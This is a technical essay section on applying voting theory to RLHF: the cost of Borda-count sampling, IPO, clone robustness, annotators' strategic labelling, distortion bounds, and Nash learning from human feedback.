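In the four-candidate example, the assumption holds and there are no unanimous pairs. O has a Copeland score of 3, and A, B and C have 1 each. O fails the check for first place. With ties broken alphabetically, A passes it, O then passes the check for second place, and B takes third, so the ranking is A, O, B, C. Leximax Borda returns the same ranking. Under a different tie-break, B or C would come first, and O would still be second. Every linear rule has to put A, B or C first, although two of the three voters prefer O to whichever candidate that is.

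## How many comparisons does the Borda count need?

A Borda score is an average win rate, so it can be estimated from far fewer comparisons than a complete count needs. A complete count requires every voter to judge every pair of responses, which is the obvious reason to call the Borda count impractical for RLHF.

### The complete count

With m responses there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, which is 36 for nine responses, 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand. Each voter has to judge every pair unless their preferences form a consistent ranking. In that case, a developer can choose each question based on the earlier answers and sort nine responses with 19 comparisons. Even with this method, it is impractical to ask a voter to rank a thousand responses to one prompt.

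A language model can write far more than a thousand responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, and without a limit on length the number is infinite. Nobody can add up points over such a set, but the average win rate still makes sense once the developer decides how to choose the opponents, for example by sampling them from the language model.

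New responses also have no votes, so the reward model has to predict their scores. This is true under any voting rule, including the one Ge and colleagues propose, so it is no reason to reject the Borda count in particular.

### Estimating a win rate by sampling

To estimate one response's Borda score, draw an opponent at random, show both responses to a randomly chosen annotator, and record whether the response wins. Repeat this n times with fresh draws and take the share of wins. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent draws, limits the error:

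P(the estimate is off by ε or more) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The right-hand side is at most 5% when n is at least log(40)/(2ε²). An error of 0.05, or five percentage points, therefore requires 738 comparisons, regardless of how many responses or voters there are. Halving the error quadruples the number of comparisons to 2,952. The bound is conservative, and the usual normal approximation gives about 385 comparisons for an error of 0.05.

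To estimate the scores of nine responses, all within 0.05 with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 1,180 comparisons per response. Each comparison counts for both responses in it, so the total is about 5,300. This sample stays the same size however many voters there are, while a complete count would take 36,000 comparisons with a thousand voters and 36 million with a million.

Sampling is a poor choice for small electorates and close results. The 23 voters in the first example can determine the order C, B, A with 69 comparisons. C leads B by only about two percentage points, so using random draws to estimate each score to within half that gap would take about 15,600 comparisons per response.

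Ge and colleagues argue that their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to PO, is practical because it needs only majority directions and unanimous preferences, which a developer could approximate by sampling. A developer could also estimate the Borda count by sampling, and sampling suits it better. If voters split 52 to 48 on a pair, the developer needs about 3,745 labels to establish the majority direction with 95% confidence using Hoeffding's inequality, and the Copeland rule needs the direction for every pair. Getting one direction wrong changes a response's Copeland score by a whole win, whereas a small error in one win rate barely changes its Borda score. Unanimity is even harder to establish, since no sample can rule out a rare dissenter. If the objection to the Borda count is the size of the full tally, it applies more strongly to leximax Copeland.

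### Ranking by counting wins

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how many comparisons it takes to find the best k of n items. Their method ranks items by how many comparisons each one won. They call it Copeland counting, but it is a Borda count in the terms used here, because the scores it estimates are average win rates.

In their model, a random selection of pairs gets compared, and each item takes part in about N comparisons. Let Δ be the gap between the average win rates of the k-th and (k + 1)-th items. Counting wins finds the right k items, with a probability of error of at most 1/n^14, if

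Δ ≥ 8 × √(log n / N).

They also prove that if the 8 is replaced with 1/7, there are populations for which any method errs at least one time in seven. Counting wins therefore needs at most a constant factor more comparisons than the best possible method.

That constant is large. For a hundred items and a gap of ten percentage points, the guarantee requires about 29,500 comparisons per item, while the lower limit is about nine. Part of the difference comes from the guarantee's very small probability of error. With 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 1,660 comparisons per item.

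The guarantee holds for any win rates, even ones that form cycles. The lower limit applies even if the data follow a BT model, so assuming that model can't reduce the number of comparisons needed in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Shah and Wainwright also tested an algorithm designed for BT data, and it did poorly on data that didn't follow the model.

Recovering the complete ranking takes many more comparisons, because the gap between every pair of neighbours must be large enough to detect. Among a hundred items, the smallest gap is at most about one percentage point. If the better item in each pair wins with the same probability, 1/2 + γ, counting wins needs on the order of n³ log n / γ² comparisons in total, far more than the number of pairs. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to separate good responses from bad ones, but not to order a hundred responses of similar quality.

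### The data developers have

Reward-model datasets rarely contain even a few dozen judgements per response. *Preference Packing* (2026) reports that almost all open-source preference datasets consist of pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the typical case as N/2 comparisons for N responses, so each response is compared with one other, once. It contrasts this with a public leaderboard on which users had made 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, more than 26,000 per chatbot.

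Newer datasets are similar. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) evaluates reward models on 22,561 pairs pooled from public datasets. These pairs cover 12,554 prompts, an average of fewer than two pairs per prompt. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces 6,858 comparisons of websites built by AI agents, each judged only by the user who requested the websites. *HelpSteer3-Preference* had three to five annotators for each of its 40,476 pairs, but its developers kept only the three annotations that agreed most and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. This filtering is sensible if disagreement is error, but if disagreement reflects different preferences, the filtering pushes the recorded win rates towards 0 and 1.

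A few datasets come closer to a proper vote. For a project on public input, OpenAI had each participant rank four responses to a prompt, which is a complete Borda ballot. HyperAI's *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset* lists 18,384 evaluations of 1,078 prompts, or about 17 ballots per prompt. A developer can tally these exactly, but 17 people are a small sample of the public. Hoeffding's inequality gives these margins at 95% confidence:

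| Data | Independent judgements per item | Margin of error for a win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison per response | 1 | No useful bound |
| Three annotators per pair | 3 | 78 points |
| OpenAI's rankings of four responses | 17 | 33 points |
| Chatbot leaderboard | 26,000 | 0.8 points |

More labels would not necessarily help, because their format matters too. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons in which at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts. The annotators picked their favourite of four responses. If a developer turns each choice into three comparisons, one against each rejected response, then a's recorded win rate against b is f(a)/(f(a) + f(b)), where f(a) is the share of annotators who chose a. The BT model fits these rates exactly with r(a) = log f(a), so the reward ranks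 the four responses by their number of first-place votes, as plurality rule does. If the preferences of the five voters in the earlier example were collected this way, A would rank first instead of B.

The choice of pairs can also bias the estimates. For example, *RightDiff* (2026) trains its model in the last stage on 5,000 pairs that an earlier version judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. Training on such pairs may be an efficient way to teach a model to judge, but a response's share of wins among them doesn't estimate its win rate against random opponents.

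Giving every response in *HelpSteer3-Preference* the 738 comparisons needed for a proper estimate would take about 30 million comparisons, even if each one counts for two responses. At a minute per comparison and the $28 to $90 an hour that the annotators of Community Alignment earned, this would cost between $14 million and $45 million. A large developer could afford that, but it would get accurate scores for only 81,000 responses, and the next model would write different ones. A developer does better to spend the money on comparisons of many different responses and let the reward model generalise.

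### When poor responses are costly to show

Some comparisons come from users who want a good answer, not from paid annotators. Showing them a poor response to learn about it then has a cost. The dueling bandit problem describes this situation. In each of T rounds, a learner picks two items and sees which one wins. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, measure the cost by the Borda regret. If B(i) is the Borda score of item i, i* is the item with the highest score, and i_t and j_t are the items picked in round t, then

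Regret(T) = the sum of 2B(i*) − B(i_t) − B(j_t) over all T rounds.

A round costs nothing only if both items are as good as the best one.

A learner can easily identify the Borda winner by comparing each item with random opponents and treating its wins as an ordinary score. But random opponents are usually mediocre, and each one adds to the regret, so a learner that keeps using them has regret proportional to T.

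Wu and colleagues study a version in which each pair of items has a feature vector φ_ij with d entries, and i beats j with probability μ(⟨θ, φ_ij⟩), where μ is a known increasing function. Because the features describe pairs rather than single items, the majorities can form cycles. They prove that any algorithm's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as d^(2/3) × T^(2/3), and give an algorithm that achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

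The worst case has equal numbers of good and bad items. Any two good items beat each other half the time. Good items beat bad ones about three quarters of the time, and only small differences in these win rates determine which good item has the highest Borda score. To find it, the learner has to keep picking bad items, which adds at least 1/4 to its regret each time. It can't discard the bad items early and explore the rest with less regret, as it could in an ordinary bandit problem, where each item has its own score.

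The exponent follows from a trade-off. Suppose the learner explores for the first n of T rounds, with constant regret per round, and then always picks the item that looks best. After n comparisons the error in the scores is roughly 1/√n, so the remaining rounds add about T/√n regret. The total, n + T/√n, is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), and is then also about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds this is roughly 10,000, compared with 1,000 if regret grew as √T.

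Regret of order d√T is possible when φ_ij is the difference between the two items' feature vectors and μ is the logistic function, which gives the BT model with a linear reward. Wu and colleagues exclude this case because it implies a single true ranking, whose top item is both the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner. A learner that doesn't assume people agree on one underlying score may therefore be unable to avoid the higher rate.

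This matters little for standard RLHF, because paid annotators compare responses before anyone deploys the new model, and a poor response wastes only their time. Regret matters for a product that asks its users to choose between two answers, but even there the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

### Predicting which responses win

Sun and colleagues propose a method that estimates win rates directly. They split each comparison into two examples, labeling the winner 1 and the loser 0. They then train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and a single response, without the response it was compared against. The reward is the logit log(s/(1 − s)), where s is the predicted probability that the label is 1.

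If a response wins a share q of its comparisons and the classifier predicts a win with probability s, the response's part of the usual classification loss is −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s), which is smallest when s = q. A classifier that can score each response freely therefore learns the average win rate, which is the Borda score. For the five voters, it predicts 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C, with logits of about 0.85, 0.41 and −1.39. The BT fit gives the same order, as it must when every pair is equally common, but the classifier does not assume a formula for how two rewards determine a choice.

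But the classifier's scores depend more on which opponents each response faced. In the example where a beat c in 6 of 10 comparisons and c beat the weak response b in 100 of 101, the classifier scores c at about 94% and response a at 60%. BT accounts for b being weak and ranks a first. The classifier's scores are comparable only if all responses face opponents from the same pool.

Sun and colleagues justify the method differently, by assuming that each response has a true utility and that annotators make fewer mistakes when two utilities are further apart. A reward then only has to put responses in the true order, not predict exact probabilities. Under these assumptions, the Borda order is the true order. When people want different things, there is no true order, but the classifier still estimates average win rates.

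Neither method needs 738 comparisons per response, because the model pools evidence from similar responses. Sun and colleagues prove that a BT reward computed by a neural network approaches the true reward as the number of comparisons n grows, even if annotators compare each response only once. The theorem assumes that the BT model is true and that the reward varies smoothly with the embedding. The guaranteed rate is extremely slow when the embedding has many dimensions. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−s/(s + d)), where s measures smoothness and d is the number of dimensions. With s = 4 and d = 100, halving the bound takes 2^26, or about 67 million, times as many comparisons. Reward models clearly learn faster than this in practice, presumably because preferences depend on fewer things than the embedding has dimensions. The theorem therefore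 doesn't establish that any particular sparse dataset is large enough.

A classifier whose logit is linear in fixed features can't rank O above all three corners of the triangle, no matter how many comparisons it trains on.

### Identity preference optimisation

A developer can also train the language model on win rates without estimating them first. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, call their method identity preference optimisation (IPO). It chooses a policy π, meaning the probabilities with which the model gives each response, to maximise

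the average win rate of π against μ − τ × KL(π, π_ref).

Here μ is the fixed policy that supplies the opponents and π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref, and τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. This is the usual RLHF objective with B(y), the Borda score of response y against opponents from μ, in place of the learned reward. The best policy is

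π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(B(y)/τ).

Suppose μ and π_ref are both uniform over A, B and C, and a response compared with itself counts as a tie. The five voters' Borda scores are then 63% for B, 57% for A and 30% for C. With τ = 0.1, the trained model outputs B 65% of the time, A 33% and C 2%.

Calculating B(y) for every response would require the full tally again. IPO avoids this with a loss that uses each comparison once. Let h be the logarithm of π(y⁺)/π(y⁻) minus the logarithm of π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻), which measures how far training has moved the odds towards the preferred response. The loss for one comparison is

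(h − 1/(2τ))².

This is the squared loss from the regression on Borda scores, with the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y) as the reward and a target lead of 1/(2τ) instead of 1. As before, the unrestricted minimum gives each response its Borda score, up to scaling and an added constant, even though each label reflects only one pair.

Azar and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent overfitting. If y beats y′ in every recorded comparison, perhaps because there was only one, the BT loss keeps falling as the reward gap between them grows without limit. The best policy then never gives y′, however strong the penalty. IPO uses win rates, which lie between 0 and 1, so it changes the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/τ).

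The derivation assumes that both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, that μ and π_ref can produce the same responses, and that the policy can give each response any probability. Real datasets often violate the first assumption. For example, the two responses to a prompt in *HelpSteer3-Preference* always come from different models. Language models violate the third assumption because they share parameters across responses.

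Even a perfect fit doesn't make the model favour the winner of every comparison, because the Borda scores determine only how much training raises each response's probability, not its final value. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that if the reference model π_ref favours the losing response strongly enough, the trained model can still favour that response at zero loss. With τ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the winner over the loser by e^5, or about 148. If the reference model produced the loser 400 times as often as the winner, the trained model still produces it 2.7 times as often.

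Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small artificial problems, but later work has extended it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) studies a version that collects new comparisons during training. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) adds constraints, such as a limit on harmfulness, and proves guarantees for finite samples. It also cites a proof that minimising the IPO loss on comparisons between the current model's own responses amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average. The responses being compared against then change as the model does, so the result is no longer a Borda count against a fixed pool. Neither IPO nor the win-rate classifier has replaced the BT loss, which is still the most common objective for reward models according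 to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

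## What happens when a model is trained towards the Borda winner?

Suppose a developer knows every response's Borda score exactly and trains a language model towards the highest-scoring response. That winner still depends on which responses the developer chose to compare, and annotators can change it by mislabelling. The winner may also be worth less to people on average than another response. Other comparison-based methods have similar problems, and the Borda count is sometimes not much worse.

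### Near-duplicate responses

In the five-voter profile, every voter ranks C directly below B, and B wins only because C is a candidate. Voting theorists call B and C clones because no voter ranks another candidate between them. They consider it a defect for a rule's result to depend on how many clones a candidate has, and the Borda count has this defect.

Language models routinely produce clones, which are unusual in elections. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a model's responses to a prompt are clustered around a few answers and styles, so one answer can appear in many versions that differ only in wording, order or length. A developer can merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to catch. The number of versions in the pool then depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses, which has little to do with what annotators want.

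In the five-voter example, though, adding a mere paraphrase of B would not make B win. B gains from C's presence because every voter finds C slightly worse. If the voters chose between B and C at random, B would get only 2.5 votes against C on average instead of five, and A would win by 6 points to 4.5. More generally, if there are only two distinct answers, and versions of the same answer beat each other half the time, adding versions never changes which answer comes first.

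With three distinct answers, even perfect copies can change the winner. In the profile of 23 voters, C beats B by 25 points to 24. If we add a copy of C and the voters split evenly between C and the copy, B beats the copy by 13 votes to 10, which raises B's total to 37. C and its copy each get 11.5 votes against the other, so both finish with 36.5 points and B wins.

Training can also change the pool. A model trained towards C produces more versions of C. If the developer draws the next round of comparisons from that model, each response's Borda score moves closer to its win rate against C, which is highest for B. Once B makes up most of the pool, A scores highest, and once A makes up most of it, C does. Repeated rounds of training could therefore keep moving around the majority cycle without settling on one response.

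### Weighting responses by how unusual they are

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define what it would mean for reward learning to be robust to approximate clones. For every tolerance δ > 0 there must be a distance ε > 0 such that, whenever someone adds a new response within ε of an existing one,

- the two responses get rewards within δ of each other, and
- no existing response's reward changes by more than δ.

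The definition assumes that the data record the population's true win rates, so it ignores changes due to sampling error. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard BT fit, with a penalty on large rewards, is not robust in this sense. Their alternative gives each response a a weight w(a) and minimises

−(the sum of w(a) × w(b) × p(a, b) × log σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all ordered pairs) + (λ/2) × (the sum of w(a) × r(a)² over all responses).

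The weight w(a) is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to a than to any other response in the pool. For example, if the space is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the pool has responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the response at (1, 1), placed at (0.9, 1), changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The response at (1, 1) and its near-copy share the remaining 0.42.

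The fitted rewards then rank responses by a weighted average win rate, in which an opponent with many near-copies counts for less. In the example with 23 voters, C comes first again if A and B each have a weight of one third and C and its copy share the remaining third.

To test the method on text, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward until they added near-copies to the data, after which art had the highest. With the weighted fit, the averages hardly changed. They present this as an illustration, since ordinary descriptions of Paris may not fall neatly into categories. The test also doesn't show how often clones cause problems in practice.

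The guarantee also assumes that an annotator's utility differs between two responses by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Under BT choices, a response and a very close copy then each win about half of the comparisons between them. The five-voter example breaks this assumption if B and C are close together, because all five voters prefer B to C. If A has a weight of 1/2, B and C have 1/4 each, and a response ties with itself, the weighted win rates are 57.5% for B, 55% for A and 32.5% for C. B still wins, so the weights don't help when people reliably notice a small difference.

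They should often notice it, for example when one of two nearly identical programs doesn't work. The developer also has to choose the space of possible responses. The Paris experiment used a cube in the embedding space, and most points in such a cube presumably don't correspond to sensible text. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the weighted loss replaces the problem of finding duplicates with that of specifying when two responses count as close.

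A supporter of the Borda count can reply, following Maskin, that some dependence on the other responses is desirable because it lets the count reflect strength of preference. That is a good reason to compare responses with a varied pool, but it doesn't justify letting the number of paraphrases decide the winner.

### Strategic labelling

An annotator who understands how labels become rewards may get a better result by lying. Suppose two of the three A supporters in the five-voter profile vote A > C > B, moving B to last place. The scores become 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, so A wins. If the developer collects comparisons instead of rankings, each of these two voters only has to lie once, by claiming to prefer C to B.

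Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out this incentive when they connected RLHF with the Borda count. To act on it, an annotator has to know that B, not C, is A's main rival and that the contest is close. They also have to recognise B when it appears in a pair without A. And they need some idea of what the other annotators will do, because one false ballot in this profile only produces a tie between A and B.

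Lying can also backfire. Suppose five voters rank A > B > C, five rank B > A > C, and one ranks C > A > B. With honest ballots, A gets 16 points, B 15 and C 2. If the first ten voters all move their favourite's rival to last place, C wins with 12 points, against 11 for A and 10 for B, even though those ten voters like C least.

A paid annotator who sees random pairs on unfamiliar subjects probably can't plan any of this and has little reason to try. A political campaign that organises users of a chatbot is a more plausible threat. Its members wouldn't need to know any scores, because they could mark down whatever the other side tends to like.

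Majority rule is safer in the five-voter profile. Three of the five voters rank A first, so under the Copeland rule A wins whatever the two B supporters report. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists rules that elect Condorcet winners among the possible defences, along with explicit models of disagreement and richer feedback. But such rules can be manipulated on other profiles. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever gain by lying. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule always picks a single winner and at least three candidates can win, it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship. Every non-dictatorial rule of this kind can therefore be manipulated, including the Borda count.

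*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses the theorem to show how much strategyproofness can lower the average reward. In its model, each of k labellers has a linear reward, and the aim is to maximise the average of these rewards. The paper proves that in the worst case any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average. For example, a method that follows a single labeller is strategyproof, but the other k − 1 may want the opposite.

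Ignoring the problem can also do harm. One existing method estimates each labeller's reward and maximises the average. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a single dishonest labeller brings the average reward under this method close to zero. By pretending to care strongly about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone, the labeller gains influence over the features that do matter.

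The proposed compromise estimates each labeller's parameter vector separately and takes the median of each weight. A labeller whose true weight is above the median can't raise it by exaggerating, and reporting a weight below the median can only move it further from the true weight. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible median. Labellers can still gain a little by lying, but the gain shrinks as each of them labels more examples. The guarantee requires enough labels from each person to estimate their preferences separately. It also requires that the model can adjust every feature independently of the others, which is a strong assumption for a language model.

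*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* concerns data that a developer has already collected. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers a platform that keeps collecting feedback from several crowd workers, who may misreport their preferences to increase their influence or their pay. Most existing methods for weighting workers by reliability assume that the workers are honest. The platform can't easily check whether they are, because it never observes their true preferences, which may also change over time.

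Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary RLHF. They assume linear utilities, labels without errors, and the same mix of questions in training and in use. They also assume that the trained model chooses between two responses with the BT probability instead of always giving the one with the higher reward. Each person's expected utility is then the same as if a randomly chosen labeller picked the response to each question. A labeller who lies about a pair only raises the probability of the response they like less, so labellers do better by answering honestly.

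On this account, the two A supporters gain by lying only because the model is trained to always give the Borda winner. If the starting model is uniform, choosing with BT probabilities corresponds to a KL penalty with a weight of 1. As the penalty weakens, the model gives the Borda winner more often, and the A supporters' lie works again. A developer can therefore reduce the incentive to lie by optimising less strongly, but the model will then give unpopular responses more often. In the worst case, answering like a random labeller also loses nearly all of the achievable welfare, because a large majority with weak preferences can outweigh a minority with strong ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited welfare losses from this in their four datasets.

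### The Pell Grant example

Even when everyone is honest, the Borda winner may not be the response with the highest average utility. In the college-application example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, suppose that 80% of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and 20% have low incomes. Information about Pell Grants has a utility of −1 for the high-income group and 10 for the low-income group, while leaving it out has a utility of 0 for everyone. Including the information has a higher average utility, 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but it wins only 20% of comparisons, so a model trained on these comparisons learns to leave it out.

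Now suppose the information is worth only 1 to the low-income students. The average falls to −0.6, so leaving it out is better. Yet every student would still label every pair the same way. A method that uses only the labels can't distinguish the two populations, so whichever response it ranks higher, it will be wrong for one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this is true of every deterministic method that learns from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. With only two options, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, so this example is no reason to prefer majority rule.

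Annotators' mistakes can reveal something about how strong their preferences are. If annotators follow the BT model, someone with a strong preference between two options rarely mislabels the pair, while someone who is nearly indifferent often does. A developer who could get many independent answers from one person about the same pair could work out how strongly that person feels. But pooling single answers from many people loses this information, because the logistic function is curved. Suppose 32.4% of people prefer a to b by 4 units and the rest prefer b by 1. Then a wins half of all comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent, although its average utility is higher by about 0.62.

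Asking annotators slightly richer questions can recover some of the missing information. Halpern and colleagues survey results showing that two comparisons from each annotator are enough, under certain conditions, to identify the mix of preferences in a population. Asking for the best of three responses can also be enough, and the time an annotator takes to answer may indicate how strong their preference is.

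Whether a model should maximise average utility is also debatable. The Borda count limits the influence of extreme preferences and tends to favour compromises, which can be advantages, although Halpern and colleagues note the usual objection that favouring compromises can reward blandness. Broad acceptability may be a reasonable aim for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer on a divisive subject, but it isn't in the Pell Grant example, because high-income students lose so little.

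### How much welfare can a voting rule lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a method's distortion. This is the highest average utility any response could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 3 always achieves at least a third of the best possible average utility.

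They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person with utilities u chooses a over b with probability σ(η(u(a) − u(b))). The inverse temperature η measures how reliably people choose the option with higher utility. As η grows, labels become more accurate but reveal less about strength of preference, so the distortion rises.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose η is 5 and about 20% of people have a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for all others. The remaining 80% have a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.1 for each of the others. The special response has an average utility of about 0.2, against 0.08 for each of the others, but it wins only half of its comparisons, because the minority nearly always chooses it and the majority only weakly prefers the alternatives. Comparisons between the other responses are also evenly split. If each person labels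 one pair, the data cannot show which response is special, and with many responses a guess will almost certainly miss it.

By making the majority's preference weaker still, Gölz and colleagues show that every method has a distortion of at least

D(η) = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. If each person labels several pairs, a clever method might use the connections between their answers. The bound then still applies to any method that gives a Condorcet loser no more than an even share of the probability, which includes the Borda count.

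Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda count's distortion is at most D(η)², which grows like η²/4, and at least about η for large η. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) has since closed most of this gap by proving an upper bound of 2D(η) for a large electorate whose rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends BT from pairs to whole rankings. Borda scores depend only on win rates, so the bound also applies to BT comparisons in which every pair is equally common.

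| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Borda, 2025 upper bound | Borda, 2026 upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The older bound is tighter for η below about 3.8. With either bound, the Borda count's worst case is at most twice the unavoidable loss or not far above it when labels are noisy. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound for the Copeland rule, so following majorities doesn't improve the guarantee. Plurality rule does much worse, because its distortion grows exponentially with η until the number of candidates limits it.

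### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

We can reach the unavoidable minimum D(η) by choosing a lottery over responses instead of a single winner. We compare two lotteries by drawing a response from each and asking a random person which they prefer. A maximal lottery is one that wins at least half the time against every other lottery. One always exists because the comparison is a symmetric two-player game, in which a maximal lottery is a strategy that can't lose on average.

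A maximal lottery gives all the probability to the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the five-voter profile that is A, with or without C. The 23 voters' majorities form a cycle, and the maximal lottery gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11 and C, the Borda winner, only 1/11. The lottery is maximal because its average margin against each of the three options is 0. Against A, for example, B loses by one vote and C wins by seven, so the average margin is (7 × (−1) + 1 × 7)/11 = 0.

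The proof of the guarantee is short. On the range between 0 and 1, two straight lines bound the logistic curve, one that touches it at 0 and one that joins its endpoints. Write U(a) for the average utility of a, and let L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η, which are the slopes of the two lines divided by η. Then for any two responses or lotteries a and b,

(win rate of a over b) − 1/2 ≤ η × (L × U(a) − ℓ × U(b)).

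Let a be a maximal lottery and b the response with the highest average utility. The left-hand side is at least zero, so U(b)/U(a) is at most L/ℓ, which equals D(η). In the proof for the Borda count, Gölz and colleagues have to compare both the Borda winner and the best response with the pool of opponents, so they use the bound twice, which produces the square.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced a method that applies the same idea to a language model, and tested it on summarising text. The developer predicts which of any two responses would win, instead of scoring each response separately. The model then trains against a mixture of its current and original versions until no other policy would beat it on average. Later work has concentrated on making this training stable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the self-play version of IPO may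 be unstable. It adds a step that keeps successive versions of the model close together, and applies the resulting method to large language models.

Nash learning has a clearer advantage when training must keep the model close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues show that its guarantee still holds under this constraint, while the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with η. In their example, b has a utility of 1 for a tiny minority, and a and c have 0. For everyone else, c has a utility of 1, a has 1/η and b has 0. The starting model almost never produces c, so training can only shift probability between a and b. But annotators have compared a and b almost exclusively with c. Both nearly always lose, but b loses slightly less often because of the minority, so it gets the higher reward. With η = 10, a minority of one person in 5,500 is enough for this to happen, and a's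 average utility is then about 550 times b's.

This case is extreme because it requires c to appear in the comparisons about 40,000 times as often as a or b, even though the starting model hardly ever writes c. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the starting model. A developer who collects comparisons that way avoids this case but may still face similar problems.

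Nash learning also isn't better for every population, despite its better worst case. If the five voters value their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, the Borda winner B has an average utility of 0.7, while the maximal lottery chooses A, which has 0.6. In the Pell Grant example, the maximal lottery and the Borda count both leave the information out.

### Different responses for different people

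The Pell Grant problem is easier if the chatbot knows something about the student, because it can then mention the grant only to those who may qualify. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to use such information. The developer lists groups of users in advance, and the groups may overlap. The method learns one policy whose responses depend on which groups a user belongs to. With enough data, it achieves the optimal distortion D(η) within every group at once, even if each user labels only one pair. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the model is allowed to give it, the distortion for that group approaches 1, meaning almost no loss.

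Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are small, which suggests that distortion under real preferences can be much lower than in the worst case. The method can't help when knowing a person's listed group doesn't help predict what they want, or when everyone has to receive the same answer. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised responses may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.
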